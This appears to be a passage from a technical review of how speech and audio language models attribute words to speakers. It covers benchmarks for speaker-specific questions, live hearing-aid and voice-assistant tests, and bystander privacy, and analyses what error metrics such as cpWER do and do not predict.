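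NVIDIA then put the same diarization system inside a language model, Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, released on 28 October 2026. *High-Throughput Serving of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe* (Chatterjee, Chauhan et al., 2026) describes how the model processes each recording in two parallel branches. One branch represents the speech, and the other estimates which of up to eight speakers are active at each moment. The model adds these estimates to the speech representation using a fixed set of wave-shaped patterns. In simplified form, each speaker has a pattern of numbers, and the model adds it more strongly the more likely that person is to be talking. When two people talk at once, both patterns are present, which signals to the language model that there are two voices to transcribe.

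The language model still writes one stream of text for all speakers, adding speaker tags as it writes. Many older systems instead finish the transcript first and then match the words to speakers. PyTorchKR explains that a separate component gets the times by aligning the finished words with the audio. The model therefore doesn't have to write timestamps itself, which Gemini 3.0 Flash had done inaccurately.

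Chatterjee and colleagues report that in early November Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe ranked first among 14 systems on VoiceArena's benchmark for transcripts with speaker labels. In NVIDIA's own tests, its mean speaker-attributed error rate was 15.8% on complete recordings from AMI, CALLHOME, Mixer 6 and NOTSOFAR-1. TrustList's *Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B-A4B* (2026), a software directory's summary of the model card, gives only this average, without the microphones or the exact formula.

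An average over these four collections is hard to compare with the earlier results, because the phone calls in CALLHOME mostly have two speakers and the Mixer 6 interviews always do. An average error of 15.8% could come from 8% on each of those two sets and 23.6% on each of the two sets of meetings, in which case the model would do no better on meetings than the pipelines. It could also come from 15.8% on all four sets, which would put the model well ahead of most of the pipelines on meetings.

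## Questions about what one speaker said, 2025 to 2026

Someone who missed a meeting may only want to know whether B agreed to sell the house. A language model can answer that from a transcript or directly from the recording, but a transcription score doesn't show whether the answer will be right, because it counts every word equally. Suppose a system writes "sell house" for A and "no" for B. It has missed six of the nine words, for a cpWER of 67%, but a reader can still tell what each speaker wanted. If it misses only B's "no" and "not", cpWER is 22%, but B now seems to say "we should".

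cpWER also doesn't measure whether a system would recognise the same person a week later, because the scorer pairs labels with people separately for each recording. Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026), in *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, instead use one pairing for a whole series of meetings. Their company's own system had the lowest average error, but it was still 47.1%, against 54.8% for the next best.

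In 2025 and 2026 several groups tested understanding more directly by writing questions about recorded conversations and scoring the answers.

### Ways of pointing to a speaker

*MSU-Bench* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,300 multiple-choice questions about one- to five-minute clips of Chinese and English phone calls, meetings, dinner parties, podcasts and films. Ten of its 16 tasks concern identifying speakers, for example counting them, finding who expressed a view, or judging someone's age. The other six involve reasoning about the conversation, such as working out people's roles or which remark answers which question.

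Each question has four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The nine models' scores ranged from 19% (Qwen2.5-Omni) to 77% (Gemini 3 Flash). The best model with downloadable weights, MiMoAudio, scored 56%. Qwen2.5-Omni's below-chance score suggests that it had trouble with the answer format as well as the conversations.

A question about one person has to indicate which person it means. Sun and colleagues did this in five ways. In the house example, they could play a sample of B's voice, give the time span from 2.0 to 3.3 seconds, quote "no we should not", or refer to the second person to speak. The fifth way combines several of these cues. They report accuracy for three of the five:

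| Model | Tasks | Voice sample | Time span | Combined cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | Identification | 57% | 38% | 46% |
| | Reasoning | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| MiMoAudio | Identification | 53% | 54% | 60% |
| | Reasoning | 64% | 53% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Identification | 71% | 64% | 84% |
| | Reasoning | 83% | 76% | 92% |

Time spans gave the lowest accuracy in every row but one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to overlap and rapid changes of speaker, which can put two voices in the same span. The model also has to track its position in the recording, which Gemini 3.0 Flash did very badly when writing timestamps for meetings.

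Gemini did best with combined cues, probably because they can include a quotation, which a model can find in the conversation without comparing voices. With a voice sample, the cue most like an enrolment recording, Gemini's identification accuracy was 13 points lower than with combined cues. Some of that difference may be because the questions with combined cues were easier in other ways.

### Choosing the wrong speaker

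Sun and colleagues designed the three wrong options to show what kind of mistake a model makes. For example, if the question is what B thought of selling the house, the wrong-speaker option would be that B was in favour, which is true of A. The hallucination option would be something like B wanting to rent it out, which is plausible but which nobody said. The "unknown" option would be that the recording doesn't give B's opinion.

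On the reasoning tasks, the "unknown" rate was 40% for Qwen3-Omni, 9% for MiMoAudio and 3% for Gemini 3 Flash. The wrong-speaker rate rose in the same order, from 18% to 53% to 67%. Sun and colleagues conclude that weaker models default to "unknown", while stronger ones follow the conversation but attribute remarks to the wrong person.

The printed rates are hard to interpret because they don't add up to 100%. Even with a fourth category, failure to answer with a single letter, they total only 66% for Qwen3-Omni and 87% for Gemini. They can't be shares of all questions, since Gemini got only 16% of the reasoning questions wrong. If they are shares of the wrong answers, with some left uncounted, Gemini chose the wrong speaker on about 11% of reasoning questions (67% of 16%), MiMoAudio on 19% and Qwen3-Omni on 11%. In that case, wrong-speaker errors make up a larger share of the remaining errors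 as models improve, but the best model doesn't make more of them.

Gemini also helped make the test by selecting the passages, describing the speakers and writing the questions, which eight researchers then checked and corrected. They judged 95% of the first-draft identification questions and 86% of the reasoning questions valid. When they answered the final questions, they agreed with the official answers 98% and 96% of the time, but they had already worked on those questions.

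Questions written by Gemini may favour it by suiting what it can hear or how it phrases things. An earlier version of the test, *MSU-Bench* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), used questions written by DeepSeek. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59% on that version and 70% on the new one. The score of Kimi-Audio, an unrelated model, also rose, from 35% to 43%, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 37% to 19%. The tasks changed too, so these scores can't separate a bias towards Gemini from a general change in difficulty.

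### Listening to the voice or guessing from the words

Gemini 3 Flash scored higher on the reasoning tasks (84%) than on identifying speakers (73%), which is odd if reasoning about a speaker depends on identifying them first. One explanation is that a model can often guess who said something from what they said.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HEAR Who Said What*, tested this by changing a voice but not the words. They used 887 clips of meetings and online videos, with about four speakers each. In one example, a person says "I want to eat an apple", and the question is which other remark the same person made. "It tastes so sweet" is a good guess even from the transcript alone. For each question of this kind, they made a second clip in which software repeated one relevant remark in a different participant's voice, which changed the right answer. A model that ignores voices gives the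 same answer both times, so it must get at least one wrong.

| Accuracy on finding another remark by the same person | Original clip | Both clips right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.9% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 59.5% | 8.6% |
| Guessing among five options | 20.0% | 4.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro must have answered between 48% and 51% of the altered clips correctly, about half its accuracy on the originals. Cherry's listeners also separated two messages by meaning, but they had to, because the same person had recorded both. Here the voices differed, and the models still seem to have relied heavily on the words.

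Gemini still seems able to tell voices apart, since Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right speaker 94.1% of the time when given a quotation and five voice samples. The newly spoken remarks might also have sounded out of place in a real recording, although the researchers listened to every pair and rejected any with obvious flaws.

Lee and colleagues also trained their own model, and its results are further evidence that the altered clips were answerable. They started from Qwen3-Omni and trained it on about 60,000 questions, many about clips with swapped voices from a different speech synthesiser. It then got both clips right 70.8% of the time, far ahead of either Gemini model, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was still better on the original clips. The trained model first wrote a transcript with speaker labels and then answered from it, and part of its reward came from cpWER. A version rewarded only for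 the final answer did worse, so learning to attribute words correctly evidently helped the model answer questions.

The improvement carried over to a test that a model can't solve from the words alone. For example, two people each name a favourite city, and then one of them asks, "What is my favorite city?" The model has to recognise from the voice which of them is asking. The improved model's accuracy was 97.7%, compared with 61.3% for the original Qwen3-Omni and 50% for guessing between the two cities.

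### What was said and who said it

Kwon, Kang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *M3-SLU* that models recall what people said much better than who said it. Their test has 12,873 questions about clips, mostly one to three and a half minutes long, from dinner parties, business meetings, scripted-topic dialogues and the television series *Friends*. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from correct transcripts, and people checked them. In the first task, the model gives a short answer, such as a place or an object that one person mentioned. In the second, it judges whether the person who said or did one thing also said or did another, so guessing is right about half the time.

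| System | Short answer | Same person? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labelled transcript, read by Llama 3.1 8B | 95.8% | 57.9% |
| AssemblyAI transcript, read by Llama 3.1 8B | 91.9% | 54.5% |
| DiariZen and Whisper transcript, read by Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 56.2% |
| DiariZen and Whisper transcript, read by Mistral 24B | 80.7% | 65.4% |
| Voxtral 24B, from the audio | 83.8% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B, from the audio | 77.6% | 57.6% |

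The first row shows that poor hearing can't be the main reason for the large gap between the columns. Llama read a correct transcript with every speaker labelled, so it only had to look up two remarks and compare their labels, but it still got only 57.9%. A larger language model with a worse transcript did better. The low scores therefore come at least partly from the language models' reading or from unclear questions, so the second task is weak evidence about following voices.

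The first task has the opposite weakness, because a model can partly solve it from context without telling the speakers apart, as Kwon and colleagues acknowledge. For example, if only one person in a clip mentions a city, a model can answer "which city did she mention?" without working out which speaker "she" is.

Transcripts from AssemblyAI, a commercial transcription service, scored worse than those from DiariZen and Whisper but led to better answers. Their cpWER was higher on three of the four collections and almost the same on the fourth, averaging about 33% against 30% when the collections are weighted by their number of short-answer questions. The same language model answered 91.9% of the questions from AssemblyAI's transcripts and 78.6% from the others.

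Ordinary WER, which ignores speaker labels, ranked the two correctly, at about 36% for AssemblyAI and 44% for the other. For questions that mostly require the right noun, losing fewer words evidently mattered more than labelling them well. But WER also penalises words in the wrong order, which could confuse a language model too.

Scores for the same model can differ greatly between tests. Qwen2.5-Omni got 68.8% of the short answers right in M3-SLU but did worse than guessing on MSU-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 69% on MSU-Bench but only 41% of the short answers in M3-SLU. Kwon and colleagues tested Gemini on just 100 questions, but the margin of error, about ten points either way, is too small to explain the reversal. The prompt, the form of the answer or the choice of recordings probably matters as much as a model's ability to follow a conversation.

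### Questions about office meetings

Polok and colleagues tested Dixtral on both transcription and understanding of the same recordings. On the office meetings, Dixtral's cpWER was ten points lower than Gemini 3.0 Flash's. The researchers then asked both systems about individual speakers in those meetings.

All 4,474 content questions in the test set can be answered from a transcript. One asks which city a speaker gave as an example of good dog parks, and another asks whether the speaker supported adding a dog park to a design. Other questions ask how a speaker sounded or what sex they seemed to be, which a transcript usually doesn't show. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was correct.

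| System | Recording | Content | Emotion | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixtral | Distant microphone | 54.6% | 25.4% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Distant microphone | 55.1% | 29.3% | 74.1% |
| Voxtral | Close-talk | 68.3% | 25.5% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | Close-talk | 68.1% | 34.1% | 75.0% |

Dixtral's better transcripts did not lead to better answers about content. One possible reason is that its language model has only about three billion parameters, presumably far fewer than Gemini's. A larger model might make up for misheard words by reasoning better from the rest. But Voxtral, which uses the same small model, did as well as Gemini on close-talk recordings, so the small model was no handicap on these questions when the sound was clear. It might still be one when many words are missing.

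A model may also be able to answer the questions despite missing many words. Someone who discusses dog parks for a minute will probably mention the main point more than once, while cpWER counts every dropped "the". About a third of the content questions are yes-or-no, so a model can get about half of those right by guessing. Both effects would shrink the difference in accuracy between good and mediocre transcripts, but they don't remove it. Gemini's accuracy was 13 points higher with close-talk audio, and Voxtral's was almost 14 points higher than Dixtral's.

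The test might also have favored Gemini because Google's models wrote questions and reference answers and judged the results. Polok and colleagues say that any such bias would make Dixtral look worse than it is. But Gemini had no lead over Voxtral on close-talk audio, where the same bias would apply, so a large bias is unlikely unless it made up for weaker answers by Gemini.

Gemini's task was harder in one respect because it received only a description of the target, such as the third person to start speaking, while Dixtral received the target's speaking times from a diarization system. Gemini could therefore have understood the meeting but answered about the wrong person. Its accuracy on the speaker's sex was almost the same with distant and close-talk microphones, which suggests that it usually found the right person, but this is a rough check because its accuracy was only 75% on clear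 recordings.

The most plausible explanation is that cpWER and these questions depend on different parts of the speech. To transcribe everything several people said, a system has to catch short remarks and overlapping speech, but it doesn't need to catch them to answer a question about one person's main concern. The comparison covers only two systems and one set of meetings, so it can't show how much each explanation contributes.

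When Polok and colleagues further trained Dixtral on questions and summaries from similar meetings, its content accuracy on distant recordings rose from 56.9% to 73.0%, higher than Gemini's with close-talk audio. The same training made its transcripts less accurate, adding three points to its cpWER on the office meetings. Some of the gain in content accuracy may come from learning how Gemini phrases questions and answers, which the other systems had not practised.

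### How well transcription errors predict answers

When transcripts are nearly perfect, further improvement hardly affects the answers. *SALMONN-duo* (2026) reports word error rates between 0.7% and 3.3% for a voice assistant on three sets of spoken questions. The assistant's answer accuracy was within 0.2 points of its accuracy with perfect transcripts. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) reports transcription error below 7% in moderate noise, rising to 26% and then 50% as the noise became severe. Answers got worse as transcription error rose, and better language models made up for little of the loss.

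The kind of error matters as well as the number. Shapira, Chazan and Cohen (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks*, turned transcripts of meetings, interviews and court cases into synthetic speech, added echo and office noise at several levels, and transcribed the result. Summaries became significantly worse only when WER reached about 20%, though this threshold ranged from 7% to 30% across four language models. The researchers then corrected one type of word at a time. Correcting names of people, places and organisations improved answers to questions the most for the effort involved, while correcting verbs or adverbs helped much less. The voices never overlapped, so the experiment did not measure the effect of crediting words to the wrong speaker.

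Cornell and colleagues measured the correlation directly, on the same collection of office meetings that Polok and colleagues used. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarise every competing system's transcript of every meeting in about 200 words, and instructed it to say who proposed or agreed to what. They compared the summary scores with tcpWER, the version of cpWER that also checks timing.

The correlation between error rate and summary quality was −0.51 with G-Eval, in which GPT-4o compares a summary with the correct transcript. Summaries tended to get worse as errors increased, but the error rate accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in G-Eval scores (0.51² = 0.26). The correlation was −0.34 with a standard measure of shared words and −0.15 with UniEval, another automatic judge. Some systems with a tcpWER above 50% produced summaries roughly as good as those of the best system,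 whose tcpWER was about 11%.

Cornell and colleagues also deliberately damaged correct transcripts. Deleting half the words at random gave a tcpWER of 50%, and assigning every utterance to a random speaker gave 114%. They report a clear drop in summary scores only when words were deleted, whether or not the speakers were also randomized. The summary scores therefore seem to miss most of the harm from mixing up who said what, even though the summaries were supposed to name the speakers, so the measured correlation is a poor guide to questions such as whether B agreed to the sale.

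For questions about one speaker, no comparable correlation seems to exist. The available comparisons suggest that systems with very low error rates tend to answer better than those with very high ones, but that a ten-point difference in the middle of the range doesn't reliably predict which system will answer better. A ten-point lead in cpWER gave Dixtral no advantage over Gemini, and AssemblyAI's transcripts led to better answers despite a slightly worse cpWER.

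## Listening to one person in live use, 2025 to 2026

The meeting tests all use finished recordings, so a system can process the whole conversation before it produces its output. A hearing aid, live captioning program or voice assistant has to work while people are still talking.

How long a system can wait for more sound depends on its use. *CHiME-9 ECHI* (Sutherland, Kuebert et al., 2026) describes a hearing-device challenge in which a system could use sound from no more than 20 milliseconds ahead. The online track of the REAL-TSE Challenge allowed 100 milliseconds. A voice assistant has longer, because people expect a short pause before an answer. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan et al., 2025) puts the limit for a natural-sounding reply at about 1.5 seconds. In the house example, B's "no" lasts 0.2 seconds. The hearing device would have to start playing the word after receiving only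 a tenth of it, while the assistant could wait for the whole sentence.

A live system also has to produce its output before it has heard the whole recording. In the 45-second example, C starts talking at 40 s. An offline system can collect all four seconds of C's speech before comparing the voice with A's and B's, but a live captioner has to label C's first words immediately, when it has heard too little to identify the voice reliably. If it writes A's name and corrects it two seconds later, the final transcript may have a cpWER of 0%, even though anyone reading along saw C's words under A's name. A hearing aid can't make even a late correction, because the listener has already heard the sound.

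People who join late are harder still, because they have usually given no enrolment sample. SE-DiCoW can take one from anywhere in the recording, but a live system can use only the speech it has already received.

### Live transcription with speaker labels

Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 2* announces two models. One transcribes finished recordings and can label speakers. The other, Voxtral Realtime, transcribes speech live, with a delay that developers can set below 200 ms. At a delay of 480 ms, it makes about as many word errors as Whisper, which has access to the whole recording. That comparison used recordings of one person at a time reading sentences aloud, so it is not evidence about conversation.

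Meta's Muse Voice Transcribe is a single model that transcribes speech live and labels the speakers. On 1 September, Bell (2026) reported its release in *Meta's new AI transcription model can distinguish between multiple speakers and languages*. The model also detects when someone has finished talking, according to 9to5Mac's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe for real-time voice dictation on Mac*. Meta trained it on more than 70 languages and had validated 25 of them at launch. Meta claims that the model separates more than 20 voices in recordings of over an hour without post-processing, according to Eastern Mirror's *Meta launches Muse Voice Transcribe with native support for five Indian languages*.

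Tracking 20 voices in live use is demanding because, if the speakers share an hour equally, each speaks for only three minutes, and the model may have to recognise someone who has been silent for half an hour. The number of voices a model can handle doesn't measure how accurately it labels them. Mistral's offline model, for example, tagged more than 50 speakers at some four-person dinners. Comparing Muse with the offline systems would require its cpWER on the same meetings, as well as two measures that offline scoring omits, which are how long a speaker label takes to appear and how often it changes afterwards.

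### Conversation through glasses and hearing aids

The CHiME-9 ECHI challenge (Enhancing Conversations to address Hearing Impairment) was about helping a person at a noisy table hear their companions. In each session, four people talked for 36 minutes while 18 loudspeakers around them played café noise, including other people's speech. One participant wore glasses with seven microphones, and another wore a pair of hearing-aid shells with four microphones.

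A system had to isolate the voices of the wearer's three companions from either device's recording, removing the noise and the wearer's own voice. It received a sample of each person reading a set passage. The task is target-speaker extraction with three targets, and the organisers' baseline ran once for each. The 20 ms limit didn't include computing time, so a system that met it might still be too slow on a real hearing aid.

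The organisers measured the benefit with human listeners. In the intelligibility test, 32 native English speakers heard passages of about eight seconds, once each, and wrote down what one indicated speaker said from the fifth second onwards. The score was the length of the longest sequence of words that appeared in the same order in the listener's text and the correct one, as a percentage of the correct text's length. Extra words did not lower it. In the house example, a listener asked to follow B who wrote down both sentences would score 100%, while the WER would be 125%. Sutherland and colleagues chose this score because listeners could still hear several people and shouldn't lose marks for writing down the wrong one as well. The score therefore measures whether the companion's words remained intelligible, but relies partly on the listener to ignore other voices.

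Listeners also rated the sound from 1 to 5.

| Device | System | Words correct | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | Baseline | 55.3% | 2.16 |
| | SFU-SpeechEnhance | 60.3% | 2.68 |
| | MTEC (winner) | 57.5% | 2.95 |
| | Close-talk microphones | 86.9% | 4.31 |
| Hearing aids | Baseline | 43.9% | 2.21 |
| | AHU-IEI (winner) | 59.0% | 2.75 |
| | Close-talk microphones | 85.3% | 4.26 |

The close-talk rows use the sum of all the speakers' close-talk recordings to estimate what near-perfect extraction could achieve. The best hearing-aid system closed a little over a third of the gap between the baseline and that estimate. On the glasses, listeners got fewer words right with three of the five ranked systems than with the baseline. A system from Waseda University and NTT did best there, at 63.5%, but the organisers left it out of the ranking because the team had used training data that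 wasn't on the permitted list.

Of the two winning systems, AHU-IEI's removed much of the noise but made the voices sound less natural, while MTEC's kept the voices natural but left more of the noise.

All the listeners reported normal hearing, so these results are weaker evidence of help for people with hearing loss than the challenge's name suggests. The results also include no score for the unprocessed sound, so they can't show whether the baseline improved on wearing the device switched off.

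Sutherland and colleagues conclude that the automatic scores agreed very little with listeners' ratings. The disagreement was clearest for quality. On the glasses, a standard formula for predicting overall quality gave 1.60 to a system from the team ASNTU and 1.34 to MTEC's, while listeners gave them 1.84 and 2.95. The organisers suspect that both the formulas and the reference signals may be at fault, because a clean reference is hard to make from a live recording.

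Their conclusion looks too harsh for one automatic score, short-time objective intelligibility (STOI), which predicts how well listeners will understand speech. Across the seven systems that listeners heard on each device, excluding the close-talk sound, the correlation between STOI and the share of words correct works out at about 0.90. Much of that correlation comes from the best and worst systems, and STOI could still rank mid-ranked systems in the wrong order. It scored AHU-IEI's glasses system slightly above MTEC's (0.52 against 0.51), although listeners caught 52.7% of the words with AHU-IEI's system and 57.5% with MTEC's.

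### Voice assistants when other people talk

Newer voice assistants are full-duplex, meaning they listen while they speak. Whenever they hear a voice in the middle of an answer, they must decide whether to stop.

Lin and colleagues tested five assistants from 2024 and 2025 by playing them a user's request and then adding more speech while the assistant was replying. In 200 cases the user interrupted with a new request, which the assistant should answer. In the rest, the assistant should keep talking. In 99 of these the user said something like "uh-huh", in 100 the user spoke to somebody else, for example to tell Grandma not to worry, and in 100 a stranger in the background talked about something unrelated. The table gives the share of cases in which the assistant answered the added speech.

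| Assistant | User interrupts | User talks to someone else | Stranger in background |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 58% | 63% |
| Moshi | 50% | 20% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 0% | 70% |
| Nova Sonic | 24% | 10% | 1% |

GPT-4o answered strangers more often than it answered its own user. It also went quiet about 0.2 s after the added speech began, whoever was speaking, so it probably stopped for any voice. Amazon's Nova Sonic almost never answered a stranger, but it kept talking through 71% of the user's real interruptions. Moshi usually fell silent or said something irrelevant after background speech, so its low figures are not a sign of selective listening.

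Which assistant is better depends on how much background speech there is. If a user interrupts ten times in an evening while people at the next table make 40 audible remarks, GPT-4o would make about 39 mistakes, nearly all of them answers to strangers, and Nova Sonic would make about eight, nearly all missed requests. With the same ten interruptions in a quiet car and a single background remark, GPT-4o would make about three mistakes and Nova Sonic would still make about eight.

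Following the user's voice would solve only part of this problem, because the remark to Grandma is also in the user's voice. The assistant has to recognize that the remark is meant for someone else. Gemini never answered those remarks but answered 70% of the strangers, even though they were quieter. It may have relied on the words and made little use of the speaker's voice, much as later Gemini models did on the clips with swapped voices.

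*An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) presents a newer assistant with the same trade-off. It answers side conversations and background speech less often than the open-source systems it was compared with, but it also responds to real interruptions less often than Freeze-Omni and Moshi.

Lin and colleagues synthesised all the user speech and did not vary the sound quality of the interruptions, which makes the user easier to recognise than in a real kitchen. *InteractionBench* (2026), which also tests with a synthetic user, notes that most live benchmarks work this way. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, reviewed 136 works and found 21 benchmarks that check whether an assistant achieved the right result. Only five of these use real human speech. They also point out that a test with a single user can't show whether an assistant is talking to the right person, or whether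 that person has the authority to make the request.

Tests of whole conversations may include few chances for an assistant to mistakenly answer speech that isn't meant for it. *τ-Voice* (2026) simulates customer-service calls and scores assistants partly on ignoring such speech. In one of its simulated shopping conversations with Gemini Live, the user interrupts eight times but speaks to another person only once.

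### Protecting the people nearby

A device that listens to its owner also picks up people nearby. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether audio language models can attend to a main speaker and refuse to reveal what a bystander said.

Their test set has 200 recordings, averaging two minutes each. For half of them, pairs of volunteers read scripts on their own phones or laptops, with one person as the main speaker and the other making a few private remarks in the background. The scripts covered cafés, gyms, shared living rooms, public transport and waiting rooms. For the other half, the researchers took two to three minutes of one person's speech from the AMI meetings and added 20 to 50 seconds of someone else's, 10 decibels quieter.

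Each recording comes with five questions about the main speaker and five about the bystander. Every question has five options, one of which amounts to "I don't know". The model answers all of them twice. In general mode, it should answer everything correctly. In selective mode, the instructions describe the main speaker and tell the model to listen only to that person, so "I don't know" becomes the right answer to every question about the bystander. The combined score, selective efficacy, is the harmonic mean of the four accuracies:

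SE = 4 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

Here a and b are the accuracies on the main speaker in general and selective mode, and c and d are the same for the bystander. The harmonic mean stays close to the lowest of the four, so three good results can't make up for one failure. Llama-Omni 2 averages 57.7% across the four but has an SE of only 34.0%.

| Model | Main, general | Main, selective | Bystander, general | Bystander, selective | SE |
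|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.3% | 97.0% | 65.5% | 59.2% | 75.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 96.0% | 95.5% | 48.2% | 47.6% | 63.9% |
| Kimi-Audio 7B | 96.9% | 96.3% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 59.4% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 94.2% | 93.7% | 54.7% | 31.5% | 56.1% |
| Llama-Omni 2 14B | 95.7% | 32.9% | 15.3% | 87.0% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, trained | 93.3% | 92.7% | 82.0% | 93.8% | 90.2% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini, trained | 97.4% | 94.3% | 81.0% | 96.1% | 91.7% |

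Kimi-Audio shows that a model can follow one voice well without protecting the others. It answered 96% of the questions about the main speaker correctly in selective mode, so a test with only those questions would have found almost nothing wrong. But it also understood the bystander better than any other untrained model, and it refused only 31% of the questions about the bystander. Llama-Omni 2 refused 87% of those questions, but it also refused many about the main speaker.

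A model can also protect a bystander's privacy by failing to understand their speech, so better speech understanding could make privacy worse. In the volunteers' recordings, Zhan and colleagues found that models understood the bystander less well than in the AMI mixtures and protected them better.

The last two rows of the table show the effect of extra training on about 75,000 questions. Each question came with two instructions, one to answer it and one to refuse if it concerned the bystander. The researchers trained only the language-model part, not the part that processes sound. Step-Audio-2-mini's accuracy on the bystander in general mode still rose from 54.7% to 81.0%, so the information must already have been reaching the language model. Without the answer options, the model refused 96% of questions about the bystander, up from 48%, and 1% of those about the main speaker.

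After training, both models take in more of the bystander's speech than before and withhold it when instructed. Cherry's listeners, by contrast, could report almost nothing from the ear they were ignoring. Anyone who controls the instructions can find out what the bystander said by asking in general mode. Some of it also leaked in selective mode when the researchers removed the "I don't know" option. The trained Qwen model then picked the right answer about the bystander 55% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The trained Step-Audio model got 28%, close to guessing.

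The test may not measure selection by voice either, since the description of the main speaker draws on what that person talks about, and a model could use it to sort remarks by topic. Without the description, Gemini's refusals fell from 59.2% to 45.6%, while the trained models' refusals fell by two points or less. Those models had an advantage, though, because their training recordings came from the same process as half of the test, with different speakers. Zhan and colleagues also warn that the training may fail with more than one main speaker, as when a couple shares an assistant.

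### Equal errors with unequal costs

Sometimes the assistant shouldn't ignore the other person's remark. In an example from *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), a user asks whether to order the new pasta, and a companion says, "No, let's just get the usual." An ordinary assistant may get every word right but take both remarks as the user's own. It would then conclude that the user has changed their mind and miss that the two people disagree.

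Lee and colleagues tested whether models can tell speakers apart by voice, using pairs of recordings with the same words. In one version a second person interrupts, and in the other a single person says everything. They found that current models often treat two speakers as one. Training on interruptions taught models to react to them, but the models still tended to go by the wording until the researchers added the single-voice versions to the training material. *MP-Bench* (2026) tests for the same weakness by having people discuss something and then ask the assistant which of them it agrees with. The assistant can't answer sensibly without knowing who said what.

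The usual scores for a written record treat crediting a crucial word to the wrong person as a minor mistake. Suppose a doctor asks a patient, whose son is in the room, whether the patient wants an operation, and the patient says "no". If a system puts that word under the son's name in a transcript of 1,000 words, cpWER counts one deletion and one insertion, or 0.2%. A second system credits the "no" to the patient but misses two "yeah"s that the son murmured during the doctor's explanation. Its cpWER is also 0.2%. tcpSemER, which weights errors by meaning, doesn't separate the two systems either, because it gives the same penalty for any missing or invented one-word utterance, whatever the word is.

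The second record is as useful as a perfect one, but the first shows a son refusing an operation on behalf of a patient who never answered. In a police interview transcript, the same error would attribute a suspect's denial to the lawyer, so that the suspect appears not to have answered. Someone who doubts a transcript can check the recording if it was kept, but an assistant that acts on the "no" as soon as it hears it will have placed the order before anyone can check.
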